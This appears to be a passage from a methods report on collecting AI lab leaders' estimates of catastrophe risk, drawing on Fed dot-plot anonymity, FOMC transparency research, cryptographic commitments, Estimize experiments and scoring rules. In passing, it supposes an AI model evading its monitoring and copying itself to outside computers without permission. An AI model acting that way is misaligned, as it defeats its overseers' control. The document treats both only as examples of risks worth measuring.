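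The study offers only second-hand evidence about chief executives. One lab researcher said that the leaders of their company were aware of the worries about automated research and raised them without prompting. This agrees with Coxon's account of private concern among leaders, but the researcher heard what leaders say to their staff, which they may also tailor to their audience. The same method would not protect the leaders' own anonymity. "Research scientist at a frontier AI company" could describe a very large number of people, but "chief executive of a frontier AI company" would describe about five, since Field and colleagues count only five such companies.

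## Anonymity when there are only a few people to ask

There are so few lab leaders that readers of an anonymous survey would know who could have responded and roughly what each has said in public. The respondents also know one another, and some may compare answers afterwards.

### Recovering an answer by subtraction

Suppose six lab leaders give estimates of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 25% and 40%, and the collector publishes only the mean, 17%. Anyone who knows five of the answers can work out the sixth. Six answers with a mean of 17 must add up to 102, so if the five known answers add up to 62, the remaining leader said 40%.

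Each respondent already knows her own answer, so she needs only four more to work out the sixth from the mean. Rough knowledge is much less useful. Someone who knows five answers only to within five points either way could be off by 25 points in total, and could place the sixth anywhere between 15% and 65%. A journalist who has only the public record of ranges and vague phrases therefore couldn't learn much about any one answer from the mean. The danger comes from people who know exact numbers, such as rivals who have told each other what they wrote.

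The collector could publish something other than the exact mean. The table shows what someone who knows five of the answers could then work out about the sixth leader's answer, if she said 40% and if she said 20%.

| Published result | If she said 40% | If she said 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact mean (17%) | Exactly 40% | Exactly 20% |
| Mean, rounded to a whole number | About 37–43% | About 17–23% |
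| Median (15%) | 20% or more | Exactly 20% |
| Range (2–40%) | Exactly 40% | 2–40% |
| Two answers in each of three bands: under 10%, 10–24%, 25% or more | 25% or more | 10–24% |

Publishing only the median keeps the extreme answers private, which are probably the ones leaders most want to hide, but it reveals information about the middle ones. With six respondents, the median is halfway between the third and fourth answers, and with an odd number, it is one respondent's exact answer. Publishing the range reveals the highest and lowest answers, which reporters would try hardest to attribute to specific leaders.

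Broad bands are safest here, partly because each happens to contain two people. If one leader were alone in the top band, readers would start guessing who it was. But broad bands also hide information readers need. So would publishing only the median of 15%, because readers wouldn't learn that one of the six people building these systems put the risk at 40%.

Repeating the survey can also reveal a leader's answer. Suppose the leader who said 40% retires and the other five give the same answers the next year, so the mean falls from 17% to 12.4%. A reader who knows none of the individual answers, but guesses that the other five haven't changed their minds, can subtract 5 × 12.4 from 6 × 17 and get 40.

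### The Federal Reserve's dots

The closest precedent is the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Its participants are the Federal Reserve's governors, of whom there are up to seven, and the twelve presidents of its regional banks, all of whom give speeches under their own names. Four times a year, they submit projections for growth, unemployment and inflation, along with the interest rate that each thinks appropriate at the end of the next few years and in the longer run. Since 2012, the Fed has published the rate projections as a chart of unlabelled dots. Each dot is one participant's judgement, rounded to the nearest eighth of a percentage point, according to a note in the Fed's September 2020 projections.

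The committee also publishes three summaries of each projection. FRED Blog's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, June 2026* (2026) lists them as the median, the range and the "central tendency", which is the range that remains after the Fed drops the three highest and three lowest answers. Dropping those answers is a sensible way to protect outliers among 19 people, but with six lab leaders it would remove every answer.

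Readers of the Fed's dot plot can't tell which inflation forecast came from the person behind a particular dot. This makes participants harder to identify, because a combination of answers is more distinctive than any one of them. The Survey of Professional Forecasters can publish each panellist's answers together because its panel is larger and less famous. A survey that asked lab leaders about extinction, a million deaths and the arrival of superintelligence would do better to follow the Fed and publish the answers to each question separately.

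The anonymity is temporary. The Fed releases the linked projections after five years and names the person behind each dot after ten, according to *Warsh's Communications Dilemma* on the economics blog Money and Banking.

Analysts don't wait that long. In December 2025 the committee cut rates by a quarter of a point, with two members publicly voting for no change. The dot plot showed that six participants favoured no change. Continuum Economics' *FOMC eases by 25bps, dots unchanged from September* (2025) subtracted the two named dissenters from the six and inferred that four people without a vote had opposed the cut. Only seven of the 19 participants lacked a vote, so even before reading their speeches, an outsider could put the chance that any one of them had opposed the cut at more than one in two. The inference could be wrong, since a member may vote for a cut she doesn't favour. Lab leaders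 don't vote publicly on catastrophe, but they sign open letters and testify to legislators, and readers could use those statements in the same way to narrow down who gave which estimate.

Hiding names for a time may not make the projections candid either. *Strategic behavior of Federal Open Market Committee board members* (2013), by Yoshiyuki Nakazono, presents members' own forecasts as evidence that they behave strategically. Members care about policy as well as their reputations. Each uses a dot to state what the interest rate should be, so a member can use it to argue for a policy, even if nobody knows whose dot it is. A lab leader could use an unnamed catastrophe estimate in the same way.

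### The missing dot

On 17 June 2026 the Fed published only 18 interest-rate projections, or "dots", and did not say who had left one out. Saphir reported in *Fed chief Warsh appears to forgo a 'dot' indicating his rate-path view* that analysts would be quick to suspect Kevin Warsh, who had become chair three weeks earlier, because he had long criticised the Fed's forecasts and was the only newcomer since the previous round. Warsh confirmed that afternoon, "I did not submit a, a dot", and added that it didn't help him conduct policy (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference*, 2026).

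Only 17 participants gave a projection for 2028, so somebody besides Warsh skipped that year, but Saphir doesn't guess who. The Fed also omits the name when it notes that a participant gave no longer-run rate, but Saphir identifies James Bullard, then president of the St. Louis Fed, as someone who regularly withheld that figure. People can identify an abstainer when they know who objects to the question. If five of six lab leaders answered a survey, readers would first suspect anyone who had publicly said that nobody can estimate such a risk.

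Of the 18 participants whose dots did appear, Saphir counted nine who expected to raise rates by the end of the year, eight who expected to hold them and one who expected a cut. Readers can give anonymous estimates like these more weight than the people who gave them intended. Warsh told reporters that his colleagues had submitted their projections in pencil, "with the big erasers", and that he hadn't heard much conviction, but a reporter at the same press conference pointed out that markets were treating the nine dots as a signal of what the Fed would do.

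Warsh set up a task force to review the Fed's communications, including the dots, and hoped it would finish by the end of the year. In July the Fed named Peter Fisher, Arminio Fraga and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, as its leaders. They are to work independently and report to the rate-setting committee (Federal Reserve, 2026). Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed’s forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, considers the dot plot more trouble than it is worth, but Money and Banking's *The Fed's Five Task Forces* recommends keeping the dots and putting names on them, since readers can't otherwise see whose reading of the economy has proved accurate.

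The review had not announced a decision about the dots by mid-November 2026. The Fed published a dot plot as usual in September. On 28 October Warsh announced that some future meetings would deal only with long-term strategy, but his opening statement didn't mention the dots. In a guest article published on 12 November in *The Fed* (Kotok, 2026), the economist Martin Barnes treated the task forces' conclusions as still to come. He called the dots "a step too far" and said that the Fed's economic forecasts rarely differ from the consensus.

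### How members behaved once they knew the public would read their words

The same committee also went through the opposite change, from secrecy to publicity. The Fed had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes, and members believed staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, discovered and revealed that staff had first transcribed every tape and kept the transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later agreed to publish all future ones after five years. Economists can therefore compare what members said when they thought their words would stay secret with what they said when they expected publication.

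Greenspan had warned Congress that publicity would make members afraid to voice half-formed ideas and the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Ellen Meade and David Stasavage tested this in 2008 with transcripts of 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997. They looked at whether members disagreed with Greenspan's proposals during discussion, where disagreement was far more common than in formal votes. Members became less likely to voice disagreement after 1993, which Meade and Stasavage interpreted as conformity.

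Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, objected that a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead, since the economy also changed and members may have had less to disagree about. They also thought publicity could help, because people who expect outsiders to read their words have a reason to prepare better. They call this the *discipline effect*.

To separate these effects from changes in the economy, Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Outsiders are still forming an opinion of a newcomer, so she has more to gain or lose from what they read. If concern for reputation explains the changes after 1993, newcomers should have changed more. They used a computer program to sort what each person said into topics, and analysed the two main parts of each meeting separately.

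In the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, newcomers began to cite more numbers and cover more topics than before, relative to their experienced colleagues, which looks like discipline. In the less scripted discussion of what to do about interest rates, they interrupted less, kept to a narrower range of topics and used less dissenting language. That suggests conformity, so Greenspan was at least partly right.

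Hansen and colleagues then tried to find out which effect mattered more. They scored a member as influential if her colleagues later took up the topics she had raised, especially if those colleagues were influential themselves. After 1993 newcomers became more influential, particularly over Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues concluded that newcomers were contributing more information despite conforming more, and that discipline was at least as strong as conformity. But influence over topics is an indirect measure of information. Greenspan could have taken up a newcomer's topic because she had prepared it well, or because he too was now speaking for the record.

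*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) uses deliberations from 1970 to 2008 to estimate how often members would have recommended the right policy under secrecy and under transparency. Outsiders see only the committee's decision under secrecy, but see each member's recommendation under transparency. In the model, the economy needs either looser or tighter monetary policy. Each member receives a noisy private signal about which it needs, has her own leaning towards one or the other, and wants outsiders to think her an expert.

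Members did better under transparency when the economy needed looser policy, and better under secrecy when it needed tighter policy. For a public that minds both kinds of mistake equally, transparency was better throughout the period, mainly because it led members to suppress their own leanings in order to look competent and unbiased. Transparency also made members more likely to conform and to contradict what the public already believed, but the benefit outweighed this harm.

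Iaryczower and colleagues also distinguished between members agreeing because they had similar evidence and members agreeing for the sake of their reputations. The second kind of agreement was close to zero under secrecy. Under transparency, it rose among governors but fell among regional presidents.

Unlike Hansen and colleagues, Iaryczower and colleagues think that members would have prepared properly without publicity, because members have large staffs and the decisions matter a great deal. If they are right, publicity improved the advice mainly by restraining bias. A lab leader would probably answer a catastrophe survey without much help from staff, so publicity could have a larger effect on how well she prepares.

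These findings weaken the case for secrecy, because a real group of prominent people gave better answers, on balance, when they expected to be held accountable for them. But the committee's audience wanted members to be impartial and could later check their advice against the economy. Some of a lab leader's audience owns shares in her company, and nobody will be able to check an estimate of extinction. Publicity might therefore encourage the bias that it restrained at the Fed. Committee members also knew who said what before 1993, despite the secrecy, so these studies can't show what they would have said if their colleagues couldn't identify them.

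The discipline effect appeared in prepared remarks, and conformity in spontaneous discussion. This suggests that a collector could ask lab leaders to write down their reasons in advance for later publication, and keep their numbers confidential for longer than the reasons.

### Protecting a small group

The simplest protection is a confidential survey run by a trusted collector, perhaps a university or a statistical agency, that publishes only a summary. Before it sees any answers, the collector should fix the rules, including the probability bands for grouping answers, the minimum number of respondents and whether it will reveal that someone declined. Otherwise it may have to choose between exposing a leader who is alone in the top band and redrawing the bands to hide her, and readers who notice the change will guess why. If the collector doesn't need to track how the leaders' views change,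 it can destroy the list linking names to answers once it has checked that the leaders replied in person.

Delaying publication for five years, as the Fed does, protects respondents from some audiences more than others. A five-year-old estimate is unlikely to move a share price. But Hansen and colleagues point out that committee members still care what people will think of their expertise five years later, and the members who changed their behaviour after 1993 knew that the transcripts would stay closed for that long. A delay also makes the answers less useful, because if leaders estimate the risk of catastrophe over the next decade, half of that decade will have passed by the time their estimates are published.

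Asking more people makes subtraction much harder. Suppose the collector surveys ten senior people at each of six companies and publishes the mean of the 60 answers, rounded to a whole number. Someone who knows 59 of the answers can only narrow the last one to a 60-point range, compared with a six-point range in a survey of six people. But if the collector releases exact means for all 60 people and for the 54 who are not chief executives, anyone can calculate the chief executives' mean by subtracting one total from the other.

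A wider pool also changes what the survey measures. A head of safety research may know more about a model's behaviour than the chief executive, but the chief executive decides whether to release it. If chief executives and their senior staff hold different beliefs, an average of 60 senior people will mostly reflect the staff's beliefs.

### Computing an average without a collector

Leaders who don't trust anyone to collect their estimates could use *secure multi-party computation*, cryptographic methods that let several people compute a result from their data without showing the data to anyone. For an average, the method can be simple enough to do by hand.

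Suppose three leaders, A, B and C, have estimates of 10%, 25% and 40%. Each splits her number into three random-looking pieces, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. She chooses the pieces so that the last three digits of their sum give her estimate. For example, A picks 312 and 845 at random and then needs 853, because the three add up to 2,010, which ends in 010.

| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C |
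|---|---|---|---|
| A's estimate (10) | 312 | 845 | 853 |
| B's estimate (25) | 604 | 119 | 302 |
| C's estimate (40) | 77 | 530 | 433 |
| Last three digits of the column total | 993 | 494 | 588 |

Each leader adds up the pieces she holds and announces the last three digits of the total. The announced numbers add up to 2,075, which ends in 075, so the three estimates add up to 75 and their mean is 25%. Before the announcement, A has seen only 604 from B and 77 from C. She can't infer anything about their estimates from these numbers, because any estimate could have produced them.

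Employers in Boston have used secure multi-party computation to measure pay gaps. The Boston Women's Workforce Council and computer scientists at Boston University developed a system that combines companies' payroll figures, which lets the council publish average pay by sex and race without seeing what any one company pays. More than a hundred employers took part in 2017. Many competed for the same workers and would have had good reason not to show one another their payrolls.

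An average across more than a hundred employers reveals little about any of them, but if only six lab leaders took part, five could pool their estimates and work out the sixth from the published mean, even though the cryptography kept the inputs secret. The method removes the need to trust a collector, but the participants must still choose a result that is safe to publish. With a more elaborate version of the method, they could publish how many estimates fall in each of several broad bands instead of the mean. They also could not tell whether a leader had entered her real belief.

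### Why random answers don't work for six people

Survey researchers sometimes protect respondents with *randomised response*, in which chance decides whether a person answers truthfully. A collector might ask each leader whether her estimate is above 10% and tell her to toss a coin in private first. If it lands heads, she tells the truth, and if it lands tails, she says yes whatever she believes. Nobody can then hold a yes against her, because the coin may have produced it. (A no gives her away, since only someone telling the truth would say it.)

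The collector can correct for the coin to estimate how many people's true answer is yes. On average, half of the people whose true answer is no will say yes, so doubling the number of yeses and subtracting the number of respondents gives an unbiased estimate.

In the example at the start, three of the six leaders have estimates above 10%. They say yes however the coin falls, while each of the other three has an even chance of saying yes. The collector therefore hears three, four, five or six yeses, and estimates that zero, two, four or six leaders are above 10%. The estimate can never be three, the correct answer, and there is a one-in-four chance that it will be either zero or six.

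With 600 respondents, half of them with estimates above 10%, the coin would add a standard error of about 3 percentage points to the estimated share. With six respondents, it would add about 29 points. Weighting the coin towards truthful answers would reduce the error, but a yes would then be more likely to be sincere, so the leader who gave it would have less protection.

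## Sealed estimates given at the same time

In *sealed simultaneous elicitation*, all the lab leaders commit to their estimates before any of them sees another's, so no one can copy another leader's number or mistake it for independent evidence.

An anonymous survey hides who gave each answer, but a leader who has already heard her colleagues' answers can still follow them. Sealed estimates stay secret until everyone has committed to one, and the collector can then publish them with names. Publishing names suits a group whose anonymity is hard to protect anyway, and it keeps the accountability that seems to have improved advice at the Federal Reserve. But a leader who expects publication still has a reason to shift her estimate towards what her audience believes. She can also guess her colleagues' estimates and report something close to them.

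### Committing to a number without showing it

A sealed elicitation of lab leaders could work as follows.

1. The collector publishes the exact question, including the event, the end date and the form of the answer, and makes no changes after that.
2. Each leader works out her estimate alone before a deadline. A deadline a few days away leaves time to think but little time to compare notes.
3. By the deadline, each leader commits to her estimate, either by giving a notary a sealed envelope or by publishing a cryptographic hash.
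4. Once the last commitment is in, everyone's estimate is opened together.
5. If the leaders agree to a second round, they discuss their reasons and then commit to new estimates in the same way. The collector publishes both rounds.

Leaders can seal their estimates with a *hash function* instead of an envelope, so they don't need a notary whom they all trust not to look inside. A hash function is a public recipe that turns any text into a string of fixed length (64 characters for the widely used SHA-256). The same text always gives the same string, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the text, or find two texts that give the same string. A leader who publishes the hash of her estimate therefore commits to it without showing it. When she reveals the text later, anyone can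 hash it and check that the result matches.

Hashing the number alone would not keep it secret, because a rival could hash all 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100 in a fraction of a second and see which hash matched. The leader therefore hashes the number together with *padding*, a long random string that she keeps secret until the opening. With 128 random bits of padding, the rival would have to try about 3 × 10³⁸ strings for each percentage.

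The hashed text should also include the leader's name. Otherwise, a leader who wanted to match a colleague's estimate could publish a copy of his hash, wait for him to reveal his number and padding, and present them as her own.

With hashes, the last leader to reveal her text has already seen the other numbers, and if she dislikes the comparison, she can withhold her own by claiming to have lost her padding. Envelopes avoid this problem because a notary can open them without her help. Neither method prevents leaders from agreeing on a number beforehand.

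### The Estimize experiments

The best evidence on sealed forecasts comes from Estimize, a website founded in 2011 where anyone can predict companies' quarterly earnings. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) studied 2,516 of its users, about a third of whom worked in finance. Before entering a forecast, a user could open a page that showed the other users' forecasts and their average, and the site recorded who had looked.

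In the records from 2012 to 2015, the forecasts of users who had looked were about 0.7 cents per share more accurate than those of users who hadn't. But the more of a company's forecasters had looked, the less accurate their average was. Da and Huang estimated that if everyone looked, the average would be about 3.8 cents less accurate than if nobody did, which is a large difference given that the median error of the averages was 3 cents.

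Both results can be true because the squared error of an average equals the forecasters' mean squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose a company will earn 20 cents a share. One user forecasts 10 cents and another, working alone, forecasts 28. Their average is 19, which is only one cent off because their errors nearly cancel. If the second user sees the first forecast and moves to 16, her own error falls from eight cents to four. But the average falls to 13, which is seven cents off, because both forecasts are now too low.

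The records couldn't show that looking caused the harm, because users might have looked mainly when they knew little. So in 2015 Da and Huang ran an experiment with Estimize. For randomly chosen stocks, the site hid the other users' forecasts and their average from randomly chosen visitors, who could still see the company's past results and Wall Street's average forecast. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with the one made closest in time by a user who could see everything. This gave them 103 earnings announcements with at least 15 pairs each.

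The individual blind forecasts were again slightly worse, by about a quarter of a cent, but their average was closer to the company's actual earnings in 62 of the 103 cases. If hiding the forecasts made no difference, the blind average would do at least that well only about one time in forty.

The experiment also compared users' blind forecasts with their own revisions. As soon as a user entered a blind forecast, the full page reappeared and she could revise her number. In the pilot, which covered 13 stocks, the average blind forecast was more accurate than the average revised forecast for ten stocks, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one.

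But the blind averages won most of these comparisons by tiny margins. For Apple, the two averages differed by a hundredth of a cent. For Gilead Sciences, one of the two losses, revision brought the average almost three cents closer to the truth, which nearly offsets the margins of all ten wins combined. Across all 13 stocks, the total error was about the same with and without revision. The pilot suggests that blind averages are closer to the truth more often, but not that they reduce the typical size of the error.

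The experiment convinced Estimize, and in November 2015 it stopped showing users each other's forecasts until they had entered their own. For the same companies, the site's average forecast beat Wall Street's 56.7% of the time before the experiment and 64.1% of the time in the year after the switch. Other changes may have contributed, although the comparison with Wall Street accounts for some of them. The improvement was about nine percentage points for companies with ten or fewer forecasts and about four for those with more than 30. If that pattern holds elsewhere, sealing should be especially useful for a group as small as the lab leaders.

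These experiments mainly test informational herding. Estimize users compete for points and small prizes but don't have the career worries of Wall Street analysts, so those who moved towards the average probably did so because they took it as evidence. The experiments provide little evidence on whether sealing would help a chief executive who is afraid to give an estimate that differs from everyone else's.

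Two of Da and Huang's other findings do bear on lab leaders. Users gave less weight to their own information when the page included forecasts from influential users, those whose forecasts others viewed most, although influential users were no more accurate than the rest. The best-known lab leaders might have a similar influence on their peers. Seeing other forecasts usually narrowed the spread, but it sometimes widened it when fewer than 15 users took part, perhaps because they were trying to stand out. Sealing the estimates would also make it harder for leaders to stand out deliberately, because they wouldn't know each other's numbers.

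### Other experiments on seeing other people's answers

Professional economists also respond to their peers' numbers. Dräger, Gründler and Potrafke (2025), in *Peer Effects in Macroeconomic Expectations*, asked 615 economic experts around the world for inflation forecasts in 2022, then showed the averages to some of a second group of 1,206. For each extra percentage point in the average for an expert's region, her own forecast rose by about 0.17 points. About 40% of the effect remained three months later. Experts who had seen their peers' forecasts also made smaller errors, as individual Estimize users did when they looked at other users' estimates.

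Researchers are testing something similar on a monthly panel of financial experts run by ZEW, a research institute in Mannheim. *Determinants of Professional Forecasting* (Hack, Pavlova and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) describes a registered experiment in which each member of a random subset of the panel learns what share of forecasters gave a lower figure for German growth than their own last time. This could show whether forecasters who learn that they are outliers move back towards the group, but no results have appeared yet.

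A group's accuracy can depend on whether its members answer alone before seeing what others think. Frey and van de Rijt (2020), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, cite earlier experiments in which people first voted independently and then revised their votes, which made the group wiser. They argue that social influence instead harms the group if people see others' votes before casting their own. In their experiments, participants chose between two answers one after another. Seeing earlier votes made individuals more accurate on average but made the majority wrong more often.

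*When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, a summary from the European University Institute, describes a second experiment in which 100 people answered the same question in turn. Later participants eventually corrected early mistakes when the question was easy, but if it was difficult and the first few people got it wrong, the wrong answer remained the majority answer to the end. The chance of an AI catastrophe is a difficult question, and lab leaders have been answering it in turn for years.

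### Delphi and IDEA

Designers of expert elicitations have long combined independent first answers with a chance to revise. In the *Delphi method*, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts never need to meet. Each gives an estimate and written reasons, a facilitator circulates a summary without names, and the experts revise their estimates in one or more further rounds. A three-round study typically takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026).

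IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is a modified form of Delphi. Experts each make a private estimate, discuss the question, and then make a second private estimate, which the facilitator combines with the others'. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and bring out evidence, and the experts don't have to agree. They can question a famous participant about her argument, but they also know who she is, which Delphi prevents by keeping arguments anonymous. Both methods usually weight experts equally, though the facilitator can instead weight them by past accuracy.

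Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method with 272 experts from 37 countries. Between September and November 2025, the experts answered three rounds of questions about 24 kinds of AI risk, each rating only the ones they knew about. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. In the second and third rounds, the experts saw histograms of the previous answers and others' anonymous reasons, and could change their own answers.

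The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments carried on as they were. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. If governments and companies instead took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, their estimates stayed above 10% for five risks and were at least 5% for all 24.

These numbers measure something different from lab leaders' public estimates, even though they look similar. Saeri and colleagues counted a harm as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. Many events could cost that much without coming close to extinction. They note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030. Different people took part in those tournaments, so the wording can't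 explain the whole gap.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel of AI risk specialists may be more worried than other AI experts. The study shows that a large Delphi on catastrophic AI risk is feasible, but not that company heads would complete three rounds.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use IDEA in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* to estimate the harm from risks such as AI-assisted cybercrime. They break a risk into parts that experts can estimate separately, then multiply the number of attackers by the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. An attack has several steps that must all work, so the chance of success is itself a product. Experts use IDEA to judge how much an AI model with a given test score would change each part, and a computer simulation combines their answers, including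 their uncertainty, into an estimate of total harm.

Malcolm Murray also led an earlier study, from 2025, that used a question of this kind. As Lorenz and Fritz describe it, cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that someone would succeed in developing malware with an AI model's help. They were told to assume that the chance without AI was 25% and that a particular hacking task was the hardest the model could solve. They did this for five tasks of increasing difficulty, over two rounds. None of the experts was likely to have a public position on such a narrow question. But the 25% gave everyone the same starting point, which can make answers agree even without herding.

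Even precise questions can be ambiguous. Lorenz and Fritz had panels of AI models repeat another of the 2025 studies, on ransomware, and the models' answers to one question differed systematically from the human experts'. Lorenz and Fritz traced the gap to an ambiguity in the question's assumptions, and rewording the question made the answers consistent. A collector could catch such problems by testing the wording on a few outsiders before asking six chief executives who are unlikely to answer twice.

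### Whether later rounds spread arguments or conformity

Estimates tend to converge after people see one another's. A second round is useful if this happens because someone explained evidence that others lacked. But in laboratory experiments, people who saw only other people's numbers also converged, sometimes without becoming more accurate as a group, and they grew more confident as they did so. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* warns that such a group can seem to agree on a value that is far from the truth.

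Exchanging information did not make groups less accurate in every experiment. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments in which 2,885 participants first estimated alone and then revised after exchanging information. The effect depended on how the first estimates were spread. When most people guessed fairly low and a few guessed extremely high, the high guesses distorted the simple average, and groups were more likely to improve if some members had more influence than others. When the estimates were spread evenly around the middle, unequal influence tended to make the group less accurate.

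Catastrophe estimates can easily be lopsided. If five leaders say 2% and one says 62%, the mean is 12%. If discussion persuades the outlier to say 10%, the mean falls to about 3%. That is an improvement if she had misread the question, but it loses important evidence if she alone had seen an alarming test result. Almaatouq and colleagues studied tasks with a known answer, such as counting objects, so they could check which groups had improved. Nobody can check a 62% estimate of extinction risk that way. A collector worried only about outliers can publish the median without holding a discussion.

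The evidence from the 272-expert study is ambiguous. After three rounds, the experts still disagreed sharply about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were, so the histograms had not made everyone agree. But the survey form filled in each expert's earlier answers automatically, which saved time and made it easy to leave them unchanged. An expert who kept the same number may have been convinced of it or just in a hurry. Also, 58 of the 272 experts didn't finish all three rounds. If people who disagree with the majority are more likely to drop out, the remaining panel will look more united even if nobody has changed their mind.

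Circulating the leaders' written reasons before their numbers can encourage them to respond to arguments rather than conform. A leader who sees a rival's "25%" first may raise her own estimate only out of deference, not because she has learned something, such as that the rival's model evaded its monitoring. Asking each leader to explain any change would also help. But leaders may not want to share their best evidence with competitors, and without it they would have little to go on except the numbers.

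Leaders probably don't need to revise their estimates more than once. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports an experiment in which members of six-person groups estimated proportions over three rounds. On a 100-point scale, the median error was 11.9 in the first round, 10.0 in the second and 9.8 in the third, so nearly all the improvement came from the first revision.

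The collector should publish the first estimates beside the second. The first are the best record of what the leaders thought independently, and the second show what they thought after hearing the others. If the collector publishes only the second, readers can't tell whether six people agreed from the start or five changed their estimates to match the sixth.

### The numbers that leaders already know

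Estimize users had not usually seen a company's other forecasts before the experiment hid them. But lab leaders have heard one another's catastrophe estimates for years, and they will still remember them when they give sealed answers. The German forecasters whom Rangvid and colleagues studied also knew the average forecast already, and they leaned towards it.

A leader's own past statements also influence their estimate. Barcelona School of Economics' *The Hidden Beliefs of Professional Forecasters* summarises research by Isaac Baley and Javier Turén on monthly forecasts of US inflation. The forecasters changed their numbers rarely and in large steps, and the changes were closely linked to the consensus. Baley and Turén's explanation is that forecasters balance accuracy against seeming consistent and in line with their peers. A chief executive who told an interviewer 10% last year and writes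 30% in a sealed envelope will have to explain the change once the envelope is opened. Sealed estimates therefore also need to be anonymous if the aim is to let leaders depart from what they have said before.

As with anonymous surveys, the remedy is to ask narrowly defined questions that nobody has answered publicly. For example, a collector might ask for the probability that, before the end of 2028, a model trained by the respondent's company will copy itself to outside computers and run there for a day without permission. Leaders would have no well-known figure to follow and no earlier answer to defend. The theory of shading also supports asking such questions, since a lab leader knows much more than the public about her own models.

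Sealing estimates only partly prevents herding, because leaders know who tends to be worried and can guess roughly how the others will answer a new question. *Peer influence in macroeconomic predictions* finds that economists' forecasts of one variable respond to their peers' recent errors on other variables, which suggests that influence can pass from one question to another. But hiding Estimize's own forecasts from some users made their average forecast more accurate, even though they could still see Wall Street's average. Sealing can therefore be worth doing even when leaders can still see some other estimates.

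The collector also has to combine the answers to narrow questions into an overall estimate. Suppose that a catastrophe requires four things to happen in turn, and that a leader puts their chances at 80%, 60%, 50% and 40%, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying these gives a 9.6% chance of catastrophe. If the leader has been saying 2% in public, the collector has learned something that a direct question would probably not have revealed. But if she lowers each answer by ten percentage points, to 70%, 50%, 40% and 30%, the product is only 4.2%. Distortions too small to notice easily in any single answer can more than halve the total. A leader who sees all four questions at once can also multiply her answers herself and adjust them to match her public figure. The collector could make this harder by asking the questions months apart or mixing them with unrelated ones.

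Once the collector publishes the answers to a question, leaders who answer it again a year later will know what everyone said the first time. Repeating questions therefore makes the later answers less independent, but writing new ones each year makes it hard to see whether leaders' views have changed. Including both old and new questions would allow some comparison over time while keeping part of each survey free of earlier numbers.

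## Forecasts that are scored

A sealed envelope stops a lab leader from copying her rivals, but it gives her no reason to work out a good answer or report it honestly. A *scored forecasting commitment* gives her one. She or her company records dated probabilities for a list of *resolvable questions*, which can be answered by stated criteria on a stated date. She agrees in advance that an outside grader will compare her probabilities with what happens and publish her score or pay her based on it.

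In reputation models, forecasters shift their reports away from what they believe because the audience has to guess from those reports how well informed they are. Once a forecaster has fifty scored forecasts, the audience could look at her record instead.

### Why an honest report gets the best expected score

A *proper scoring rule* is a formula that gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting her true belief. Some sensible-looking formulas don't do this. Suppose a leader's penalty is the distance between her forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she believes the chance is 30% and reports *p*, her expected penalty is 0.3(1 − *p*) + 0.7*p*, or 0.3 + 0.4*p*. That is lowest when *p* is zero, so she does best to report 0%.

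The Brier score, which dates from 1950, squares the distance. If she believes *q* and reports *p*, her expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term on the right is the uncertainty she can't avoid. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when *p* equals *q*.

Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened. Her expected penalty is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope with respect to *p* is −*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only at *p* = *q*, so reporting her true belief again minimizes her expected penalty. The two rules differ most when the reported probability is near 0% or 100%. A Brier penalty never exceeds 1, while someone who reports 0% for an event that then happens gets an infinite logarithmic penalty.

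Scoring seems to improve ordinary forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, analysed 1,284 online participants' predictions of ten quantities a few weeks ahead, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They told one group that the five people with the best Brier scores would each win $100, and told a control group that the winners would be drawn at random. The median participant in the scored group was about a fifth of a standard deviation more accurate. These participants had no reason to prefer one answer to another, but a lab leader may care a good deal which number she is seen to give.

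### How little it costs to understate a rare event

Suppose a leader believes a disaster has a 2% chance of happening by the end of next year but reports 0.5%. The table shows her penalties.

| Rule and report | If it doesn't happen | If it happens | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, 2% | 0.0004 | 0.9604 | 0.0196 |
| Brier, 0.5% | 0.000025 | 0.9900 | 0.019825 |
| Logarithmic, 2% | 0.020 | 3.912 | 0.098 |
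| Logarithmic, 0.5% | 0.005 | 5.298 | 0.111 |

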